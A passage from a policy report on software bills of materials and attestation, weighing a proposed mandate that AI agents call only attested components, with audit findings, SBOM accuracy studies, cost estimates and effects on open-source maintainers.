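M-26-05 still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. A footnote says that contracts for cloud platforms should require an SBOM of "the runtime production environment", which Inside Government Contracts takes to mean the live system, not a test copy. If an agency rented the invoice agent as a cloud service and asked for the SBOM while the agent was working, the supplier might have to include the PDF package. The agency would still get only a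 list, probably after the package had run, but no other federal text on SBOMs comes as close to covering software at the moment of use.

### What agencies did with the forms

There is no public count of the forms the government collected. CISA opened an online repository for them, the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, in March 2024, but the federal data catalogue marks it as non-public. The evidence therefore comes from auditors at individual agencies.

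The most detailed audit concerns the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures the private pensions of about 31 million Americans. *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, examines how PBGC handled self-attestation forms for critical software, which were due by 8 June 2024. In December 2024, PBGC's inventory listed 75 critical items. The auditors found 26 forms, 16 of which did not meet the form's instructions, although agencies were not supposed to accept incomplete forms. Another 22 products had no form.

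These numbers do not add up to 75, and the auditors could not reconcile them. The inventory often lacked the product's name or the producer's name, so nobody could reliably match forms to products. One official told the auditors that "the numbers don't always make sense". The auditors concluded that the agency did not know how many of its critical products had a form.

Two producers of software used by the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) admitted that they didn't follow all the required practices. One supplied a plan to fix this but didn't explain how it was protecting the agency in the meantime, and the other provided neither a plan nor an explanation. PBGC kept using both products. It intended to accept the risk of the missing forms and said it was waiting for the Office of Management and Budget to explain extensions and waivers. Its officials also thought a small agency had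 too little leverage to make software companies complete the form properly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's auditors had recommended that it obtain the missing forms or the producers' plans, or else request waivers. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency decided on its own in December 2025 to stop pursuing forms and judged the remaining risk acceptable. M-26-05 appeared about six weeks later, and the inspector general closed the recommendations because the requirement no longer existed.

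Two modest-sized agencies can't represent the whole government, and a department with more buying power may have done better. But in both cases, the agency could punish a supplier only by giving up software it needed, and neither audit describes an agency doing so over a form. The audits also don't link missing forms to breaches or show that completed forms prevented any.

### How accurate the lists are

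The usual argument for SBOMs is based on Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that Log4j was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Many companies spent weeks finding out whether they used Log4j.

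With an SBOM for every product, a company facing another such flaw would proceed roughly like this:

1. Search the lists for the component.
2. Match its name and version against the security advisory.
3. Follow the links between components to see which products really use the faulty one, and fix those first.

The search is reliable only if the list is complete. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects, and compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package an installation uses. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found about 99% of the packages, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. On the Rust projects, Syft found every package, cdxgen more than 99% and Trivy 84%. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists.

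The lockfile includes packages used only during development, so part of the gap may come from a tool deliberately leaving those out. Prado and colleagues attribute most of the differences to such choices rather than to bugs. The standards do not say exactly what belongs in an SBOM, so each toolmaker has decided for itself, and better programming won't fix that. Prado and colleagues also warn that once the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs compulsory, a company could unknowingly break the law by picking the wrong tool.

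Matching the components in an SBOM to known vulnerabilities is difficult because package registries and the main US vulnerability database use different identifiers. The database identifies products by a code called a CPE, which a component usually gets only after somebody has found a flaw in it. A component can therefore be listed under a name that the database does not use. Supplier names are a bigger problem. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested several SBOM tools, and none reached 20% accuracy in filling in the supplier or the licence.

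SBOMs often omit the links between components altogether. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined 77,092 readable SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 52.9% left out the dependency relationships, which the 2021 minimum elements require. One company's automated system had helped produce nearly half of the files, and the share was 42.3% without them. In a further 8.8% of the full collection, most components had no link to anything else. SBOMs that suppliers send to paying customers may be better, but no one appears to have measured them on this scale.

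Some SBOMs would pass a quick compliance check and still be useless. Among those that Trivy generated in CycloneDX format, only 4.4% left out the section for dependency links, but 75.1% contained no usable link.

Zięba-Kozarzewski also tested what happens when software relies on such lists. Some companies use a program that scores the urgency of each known flaw. The program tested multiplied the score by 1 if the links showed that the product used the faulty component, by 0.5 if that was unknown, and by 0 if the links showed no route to it. When the program treated a missing link as "no route", it cut the score to zero for 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell. The test withheld the fact that attackers were exploiting them. Treating a missing link as "unknown" gave the 5 flaws nonzero scores again. The test used only 18 SBOMs, so it illustrates the mistake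 but doesn't show how common it is.

### Whether buyers use them

The most detailed recent figures on SBOM use are European. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). Most were large companies, and 13% were North American. When they bought commercial software, 39% never received an SBOM, another 39% rarely did, and 2% always did. Only 10% required SBOMs in their supplier contracts.

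Producing SBOMs is far more common than using them. While 78% had started adopting SBOMs, only 7% said they had closed the gap between generating them and putting them to use. Security and development teams were the main readers, at 34% each, compared with 5% for purchasing teams. This is a problem for one of the two reasons Friedman and Leiserson give for inventories, that buyers will choose the better-sourced product, because purchasing teams rarely see the lists.

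American officials described much the same problem at the meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarised. Suppliers put off requests for SBOMs, sent partial ones, or said that they used open-source software without naming it. Suppliers also pointed out that no government rule directly required them to provide a full list. One participant had found that a large agency could get suppliers to comply through its size alone. Others built their own lists from a supplier's source code, or observed how a supplier's product behaved and confronted the company with their findings. Participants thought going to court over a contract would waste taxpayers' money.

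Participants reported benefits. One no longer needed a full analysis of every new version of a product, because the SBOM showed which components had changed. Another expected companies to update old and vulnerable parts sooner if customers could see them. These are the impressions of a dozen people who had volunteered to spend a day on the subject.

There is even less evidence on whether SBOMs speed up the response to a new flaw. CISA says in its current guidance that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, but gives no data. Log4Shell can't settle the question because it came only five months after the first minimum elements were published, when few suppliers had SBOMs to offer. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would compare how long organisations with and without usable SBOMs took to find the same faulty component after the same announcement.

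### The revised minimum elements

On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies, including those of Germany, France, India and Japan, replaced the 2021 list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) keeps versions of the seven original data fields and adds ten. It remains guidance and creates no new requirements.

The most useful addition for agents is a hash for each component. Under the 2021 elements, the seller of the invoice agent could have listed only "mail connector, version 2.1". Under the new ones, the list should also include the file's hash, so the agent's program could check the file on disk against that hash each time it loaded the connector. The list would then supply the reference values that any integrity check needs. The list should also carry its author's signature and record whether the author made it before, during or after the build.

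CISA has also tightened the rules on missing information. The new elements call for every component, however deep, whereas the 2021 elements called only for top-level dependencies. Authors must now distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding. A customer may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

These changes assume better data than researchers have found so far. CISA dropped the 2021 advice to tolerate mistakes, saying that tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accuracy. It also wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component isn't on the list. With lists like those Syft and Trivy made for JavaScript projects, that conclusion would often be wrong. CISA's elements do not cover whether a list is accurate and complete, and a signature on the list does not prove that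 it is.

The guidance is tentative about software that changes constantly. For cloud services, CISA accepts that sending a new list after every change might overwhelm suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically instead. The guidance adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7's list.

### The medical-device rule

One American SBOM requirement does have a working sanction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse an application for approval of an internet-connected medical device if its SBOM is deficient. FDA reviewers read the SBOM before the device goes on sale. The FDA also loses nothing by refusing, unlike an agency that depends on the software it is supposed to reject.

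The rule has made companies build the capacity to produce lists of software components. *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization* (Chase, Coley and Zuk, 2026), a study for the FDA by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, drew on interviews with device makers, consultants and toolmakers. Some companies manage with spreadsheets and small scripts, while others buy commercial systems or run a central service for all their product teams. Some work closely with their toolmakers to correct errors.

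The sanction has not fixed the problems with SBOM data. Chase and colleagues reviewed a 2024 exercise in which Carnegie Mellon University had several participants produce SBOMs for the same products. The lists often differed significantly, even in the number of components. People still have to resolve names that software cannot match. Few device makers complained about this, but Chase and colleagues suspect that some have only just begun working with SBOMs and that others use a single tool, whose lists agree. They recommend that each company keep a central record of the correct name for every supplier and component.

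The study shows that companies will list a product's software components when they can't sell it otherwise. It did not cover whether the rule has made devices safer or helped hospitals respond to flaws.

### What carries over to agents

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to agree on the fields of an AI inventory before requiring one, and the American record partly supports them. Without precise definitions, tools produce lists that nobody can compare. But the 2021 minimum elements, published within two months of the executive order, required dependency relationships, and five years later about half of the published lists lack them. Besides agreed field names, toolmakers needed detailed rules for filling in the fields and test cases with known answers. ENISA's respondents asked for similar things, including a definition of a "good enough" SBOM and a suite of conformance tests. A component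 mandate would need such rules and tests before it took effect, because there is no standard bundle of evidence for agents and because a faulty verifier can look as if it is working, as Oswal and Cadeddu found with their own.

Under a mandate, a program would check the evidence, which would be an important improvement over the forms. Some of PBGC's staff never checked the forms they collected. The invoice agent's program would check a signature on every call, without anyone having to find the time. This may be the best argument the American experience offers supporters of a mandate.

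A program can also misread evidence faster and more often than a person. The scoring program that dismissed Log4Shell worked as designed on a list that had no links. The law would therefore have to state how to treat missing evidence, as the component mandate does by blocking the call.

Blocking the call is an automatic sanction, which the forms never had. However, it falls on the operator, who also controls the settings. PBGC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the risk when forms were missing, and an operator whose agent keeps stopping can do the same by adding one line to a configuration file that exempts a component from the check. A regulator would need to see those exemptions, so operators would have to log them and someone would have to review the logs. The medical-device model avoids this problem because a regulator does the check before sale. It would suit the parts that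 ship with an agent, such as its own program and bundled connectors. It cannot cover the PDF package, because nobody knows at the time of sale that the agent will download it.

The main limit on what SBOMs can teach about agents is that an SBOM describes a fixed release, while an agent's components depend on the task. Prado and colleagues excluded packages that a program fetches while running, to keep their comparison fair, so even their better results apply to an easier problem. The officials in Hamer and colleagues' account wanted SBOMs that update continuously, but regarded the idea as a dream.

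Agents are easier to inventory in one respect. An SBOM generator usually has to infer a product's components from the files it finds, and this is where the tools disagree. An agent's program makes its tool calls itself, so it could record almost every direct call with a hash or the service's address. The packages that those components load would still cause the same trouble, as would names when someone has to decide whether a signing key really belongs to the company named as its owner.

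Any step that needs a person gets harder as components arrive faster and in greater numbers. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation had a process, a database and two departments to handle 75 products, and it still lost count. A programming agent might load that many packages in an afternoon, and if a person had to review each unfamiliar one, the reviews would probably fail as the forms did.

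## What a mandate would cost and how it would affect open source

If someone has to review every unfamiliar component, the reviewer's time will probably be a mandate's largest cost, because computing a hash costs almost nothing. Other costs would fall on people outside the firm that runs the agent, including volunteers who have no contract with it. Nobody seems to have measured the cost of a rule this broad. The available figures come from official forecasts for narrower requirements, studies of package registries, and calculations based on stated assumptions.

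### Five costs and who pays them

| Cost | Who does the work | Who probably pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing attestations | Package maintainers, tool makers, model providers | Customers, through prices; for free software, the maintainer | Number of releases, especially those published by hand |
| Checking them | The operator's software | The operator | Mostly a fixed cost of installing and maintaining the software |
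| Keeping reference values current | The operator's staff, or a service they hire | The operator | Number of components and how often they change |
| Losing components that have no attestation | Employees who do the task another way | The operator, and maintainers who lose users | Share of components without evidence |
| Auditing | Regulators and outside assessors | Taxpayers, and operators through fees | Number of operators and of exemptions they grant themselves |

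A payment company can add the cost of signing to its prices, and a model provider can spread it over all its customers, but the volunteer who gives away the PDF package can't recover it through prices.

### Official forecasts for narrower duties

CISA's *Request for Comment on Secure Software Development Attestation Common Form* (2023) estimated that 16,688 software producers would complete the US self-attestation form, and that a first form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. CISA also expected 14,105 of them, about 85%, to spend six hours writing a plan to fix practices they could not attest to. It put the cost to the public at $13.3 million, or about $75 for each hour of paperwork. Those hours don't include carrying out the plans, which could easily cost more than writing them.

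DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), a procurement rule proposed that October, estimated that each contractor would spend 80 hours a year developing and maintaining a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. For 70,526 contractors, that came to 5.6 million hours, more than half of the rule's total paperwork hours. At $75 an hour, the work would cost about $6,000 per contractor and $423 million altogether. The agencies put the annual cost of the whole rule, which also covered incident reporting, at about $1 billion for contractors and $26 million for the government.

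Two-thirds of those contractors were small businesses, and the forecast used the same 80 hours for every firm. A commenter quoted by Inside Cybersecurity warned that passing the SBOM duty down to subcontractors would burden smaller companies disproportionately, because they had not yet had the resources to build the capability. Larger companies may have less left to do, since Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI inventories already. No measured cost of a working SBOM programme seems to be public, so it is unclear whether 80 hours was realistic.

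The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) forecast compliance costs of up to €29 billion for the proposed Cyber Resilience Act, about 2% of the €1,485 billion turnover of the market it would cover. The Commission expected the act to reduce the cost of incidents to businesses by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. It also expected compliance to burden small firms more than large ones, and national authorities to need extra staff and training.

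The cost figure covers secure design, testing and years of security updates as well as documentation, so it would overstate the cost of attestation. The benefit figure would overstate the benefit by more, because it depends on products having fewer flaws, and signing a component doesn't remove its flaws.

### An estimate for the invoice agent

No official forecast covers an agent that checks its components as it works, but a rough estimate for the invoice agent is possible. It needs these assumptions:

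- An hour of skilled staff time costs $75, the rate implied by CISA's forecast.
- Approving a component for the first time takes 2 hours. This is a guess, and it covers deciding whether to trust the publisher.
- Software checks every update, and one update in ten needs a person because the evidence is missing or has changed. This is also a guess.
- Each of those cases takes 45 minutes. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, reported that researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes to work out why a rebuilt package differed from the published one, which is a similar task.
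- Keeping records for an auditor takes 8 hours a year.
- The supplier's web page is exempt, because it has no reference value.

For N components that each change u times a year, the hours in the first year are:

N × (2 + 0.1 × 0.75 × u) + 8

| Components to approve | 12 updates a year each | 52 updates a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the model, mail server, PDF package and payment service) | 20 hours, about $1,500 | 32 hours, about $2,400 |
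| 24 (the same, plus 20 packages that the PDF package loads) | 78 hours, about $5,800 | 150 hours, about $11,200 |
| 500 (a programming agent) | 1,458 hours, about $109,000 | 2,958 hours, about $222,000 |

The cost rises in proportion to the number of components, so whether "every component" includes dependencies matters more than any other choice. Including them nearly quadruples the cost for the invoice agent. The guess that a person would have to look at only one update in ten matters almost as much. If a person had to look at every update, the 24 components would take 272 hours, or about $20,400.

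Later years are cheaper because the firm has already approved its components. With monthly updates, the 24 would then take about 30 hours.

The estimate leaves out the cost of blocked work, price rises by suppliers and any special hardware. Suppose the firm handles 200 invoices a month, one in 20 needs a component without an attestation, and an employee spends ten minutes on each of those. Blocked work would then add 20 hours a year, or $1,500, which is as much as the first-year cost of checking four components.

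One prevented theft could repay several years of this work, although the mailbox fraud described earlier would get past every check.

Thousands of firms might use the same PDF package, and each would repeat a 45-minute investigation that a shared service could do once. Most of the possible savings come from sharing this work, but sharing also creates the risk that a few organisations end up deciding what agents may use.

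### How much of the open ecosystem could comply today

The share of open-source packages with provenance depends on what is counted. Solarin and colleagues looked at all packages on four registries, including abandoned ones. PyPI (2025) counted the files uploaded in a year, which gives more weight to busy projects. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

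| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages on crates.io (for Rust), npm, PyPI and RubyGems whose latest release has an attestation | About May 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| Files uploaded to PyPI with an attestation | 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Popular npm packages with provenance | September 2026 | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance | September 2026 | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
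| RubyGems releases with a comparable signature | October 2026 | 5.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Maven Central (Java) packages with an ordinary signature | September 2026 | 99% | Santos-Grueiro |

Maven Central shows that a registry can make signing universal by refusing unsigned files. But its signatures identify only the key used to sign a package, not where the package was built or from what source.

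These shares understate the problem because a package's dependencies need evidence too. The agent stops unless the PDF package and all 20 packages it loads have evidence. If each had a 51.4% chance of having it, independently of the others, the chance that all 21 had it would be less than one in a million. Even if 95% of packages complied, the whole set would pass only about a third of the time. Real packages are not independent, since one project often publishes several, but a rule that covers dependencies would need nearly complete adoption before agents could work normally.

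Santos-Grueiro also measured a much milder rule. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. It allows packages that never had any evidence. In September 2026 the setting still blocked installation of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single release, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

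Users respond to such failures by making exceptions. Of 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the setting on, 37.1% exempted something, and 290 exempted whole packages rather than single versions. Another 157 combined two time limits so that the check had almost nothing to examine. An auditor who asked only whether the check was on would have passed all of these repositories.

A badly chosen reference value creates extra work too. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the signer's identity changes, and it raised at least one alert for 75.8% of packages with two or more signed releases. Most alerts came from changes in the code branch or release tag name, which npm and PyPI signatures include in the identity. Ignoring that name cut the share to 13.9%. Websites had a related problem when browsers let them specify in advance which keys visitors' browsers should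 accept. A key change could lock visitors out, and Chrome dropped the feature.

Much less is known about models. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, the site had no signing policy, and no newer figure seems to exist. NVIDIA has signed every model it hosts in its own catalogue since at least July 2025. But Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of its downloads are of models made by individuals and groups without a clear geographic base, so a signing rule would depend on many people outside large companies.

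A signature on the original model may also not cover the copy people run, as the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) suggests. Many users run a compressed version that stores weights at lower precision. The compressed version has a different hash, so whoever compressed it would have to sign it again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes production models with dozens of contributing parties, where checking all signatures becomes a bottleneck.

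There seems to be no published figure for the share of MCP servers and skills that have attestations. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined five registries that let users submit their own servers, the largest of which listed more than 20,000. A server published through npm or PyPI could use the provenance system there, but users of a server available only at a web address have no file to check.

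### Why nobody can make volunteers sign

A legislature can forbid firms to run unsigned software, but it can't easily make volunteers sign it. Maintainers like the PDF package's have usually promised users nothing, and their licences normally disclaim any warranty. They may live in another country, and can always abandon the project rather than comply. Users would then be worse off, as they might be if a tired maintainer accepted help from a stranger, which happened with XZ Utils.

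The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts volunteers because it covers free software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who makes no money from the PDF package has no manufacturer's duties, even if the package is hosted on a public registry. A company that builds the package into its product must exercise due diligence over it and report any vulnerability it finds there to the maintainer.

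The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must document a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules. Individuals cannot be stewards, because the definition covers only legal persons.

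The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess free software against the Act's security requirements. Manufacturers and public bodies that rely on a package could pay for its assessment, so the maintainer wouldn't have to.

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the component mandate would put no legal duty on volunteers, but it could affect them more harshly. The Act lets a manufacturer ship an unsigned package after examining it and finding it sound. The mandate would bar an agent from calling that package however carefully the firm had examined it, so the volunteer who maintains it would lose those users.

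### Free signing tools

Supporters of a mandate can reply that signing has become nearly free. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry once which automated build process may publish a package. At each release, the build service proves its identity with a credential that lasts a few minutes, so the maintainer has no long-lived password to steal. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), packages published to npm this way get provenance automatically. According to Sigstore, which runs free signing services, the same is true of PyPI projects that use the standard GitHub build step.

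Adoption has grown quickly from a low base. PyPI (2024) reported more than 20,000 attestations at the feature's launch in November 2024. At a 17% attestation rate, the 3.9 million files added the following year would include about 660,000 with attestations. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, describes a format for signing models that works with whatever keys an organisation already has. Its trial with the model-sharing site Kaggle showed that a site can tie each model to its author's identity.

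Trusted publishing takes more work for maintainers of large collections. According to the OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*, it must be set up manually for each package, and many maintainers look after hundreds. At an assumed ten minutes each, 300 packages would take 50 hours of unpaid work. The foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, considers trusted publishing the future but not yet ready for critical projects, partly because it would not have stopped recent attacks such as the Shai-Hulud worm. In September 2026, GitHub removed one obstacle by letting a package have several approved build processes (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Before that, some maintainers kept a long-lived password for releases that the single approved process could not handle.

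The projects that have adopted provenance also seem to be the ones for which it was easiest. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt published packages from source to check whether the results matched. Packages with provenance matched far more often, but mostly because their maintainers had better release habits. Using the recorded provenance instead of guesswork raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Extending provenance to other projects would therefore mean changing how people build software, which takes longer than switching on a free tool.

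### If agents could call only attested components

Operators, registries and vendors would adapt to a mandate, and the result would depend on whose signature the law accepted.

The cheapest way to meet a mandate would be for registries to sign everything. npm already signs each release with its own key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that Hex, the registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, does the same, and that Microsoft's NuGet offers it as an option. If the law accepted these signatures, every npm package would comply immediately. But such a signature shows only that the file came from the registry, and every malicious package in the PromptMink campaign would have carried one.

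A registry could instead build each package itself from public source code, as the Linux distribution Debian does. Debian's own statistics, cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, show that outsiders can exactly reproduce about 96.9% of the packages in one Debian release. Package registries operate on a larger scale. PyPI received almost 11,000 new files a day in 2025, and *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) reported that PyPI had one full-time safety employee.

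Open-source licences allow outsiders to rebuild packages without the maintainer's help. Solarin and colleagues' results imply that, among packages that lack provenance but link to their source code, an automatic rebuild matches the published file for about 65% on crates.io, 56% on RubyGems, 32% on PyPI and 27% on npm. These figures ignore differences that do not affect how the code runs. Most of the mismatches the researchers investigated had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. Between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to source code.

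Paid assurance would fill some of the gap. A company could review and rebuild popular free packages, sign its own copies and sell access to them. For the invoice firm, a subscription might well cost less than 78 hours of staff time. The original maintainer would get none of the income unless the company chose to share it. Companies would probably not review packages with few users.

Many operators would take the easier route and buy the agent, the model and the tools from one large vendor whose signatures all pass. That would be reasonable for each firm, but together these choices would lead agents to use less work from the independent developers who supply much of today's open software, and would leave more firms exposed to the same vendor's mistakes.

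### Registries and chip makers as gatekeepers

Whoever issues the evidence regulators accept would gain power over who can supply components to agents. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers*, npm's trusted publishing works only from build machines hosted by GitHub or GitLab. GitHub also owns npm. A maintainer who builds software on a private server can still publish to npm, but without the automatic provenance. Under a mandate, building on a private server or having an account mistakenly suspended could cut a package off from every compliant agent.

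PyPI is more open because in 2025 it added support for self-hosted GitLab servers and organisations' own identity systems. Hardware is less open, because the few chip makers would have a similar veto over machines if the law accepted only their evidence.

Registries already have much of the power a mandate would give them. npm and PyPI can remove any package, and firms accept that because removal protects them from malware. But a developer whom npm rejects can still put the package on a website, and a firm that trusts the developer can install it from there. A mandate would close that route unless the law let the firm accept the developer's own signature.

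A legislature could limit the gatekeepers' power by publishing criteria for acceptable signers, admitting anyone who meets them, and giving rejected developers a right of appeal. It could also accept independent rebuilds as evidence. However, each added signer is another organisation that an attacker can compromise, so admitting more signers to protect competition weakens the assurance.

### Cheaper designs

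One alternative requires no signatures. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, and tested what different rules would have done.

| Rule | Malicious releases refused, of 41 | Effect on honest releases |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones | 17 | 60 flagged within 90 days of the incidents, 56 of them from one package |
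| Refuse all releases without evidence | 41 | 367 of 874 refused in the same periods |
| Wait one day before installing | 36 | All arrive a day late |
| Wait seven days | 40 | All arrive a week late |

Refusing every release without evidence is the policy closest to the component mandate. It blocked every attack, but also 42% of the honest releases. The one-day wait blocked almost as many attacks and required nothing from maintainers. Santos-Grueiro assumed that the malicious releases carried no evidence, but attackers who expect a check can often add some.

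Waiting before installing new releases works only if someone else notices the malware first, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the rule makes an exception for them. It would have done little against PromptMink, which lasted seven months. It also does nothing about impostor servers or substituted models, which attestation can catch.

Legislators could also keep attestation but apply it to fewer agents or components.

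| Design | What it would cover for the invoice agent | Main saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses only | Nothing, if the law used the AI Act's categories | Most operators have no new duty | Misses agents that move money |
| Public procurement only | Nothing, unless a government body uses the agent or buys from the firm on that condition | The state can test the rule on its own suppliers | Agencies may waive it, as they did with the forms |
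| Components that can spend money, run code or reach sensitive data | The model, mail server, PDF package and payment service | Agents with harmless tools are exempt | Somebody has to decide what each component can reach |

The AI Act's high-risk list covers uses that affect people's rights and safety, so it does not include paying invoices. The incidents described earlier also fit the list poorly.

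Requiring attestation through procurement would limit the cost to companies that choose to sell to the government, although by the 2023 forecast that could still be tens of thousands of firms, most of them small. It would also produce the cost measurements that are now missing.

The rule about spending, code and data matches the risk more closely. It would require attestation for the payment service but not for a tool that supplies the weather to a news summary. All four of the invoice firm's components qualify as the firm runs them now, so the rule would save it nothing unless it changed its setup. The PDF package can reach sensitive data only because it runs in the same place as the firm's credentials and documents. If the firm ran it in an isolated process that could read only one invoice at a time and had no network connection, a sensible rule could exempt it and the 20 packages it loads.

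On the earlier assumptions, the three remaining components would take about 17 hours in the first year, or $1,250, compared with $5,800 for all 24. Setting up the isolation would use up some of the saving. But a volunteer's unsigned package would stay usable, and isolation would limit the damage from a hostile package with a valid signature, as Aun and colleagues' experiment showed. A regulator would still have to test the isolation.
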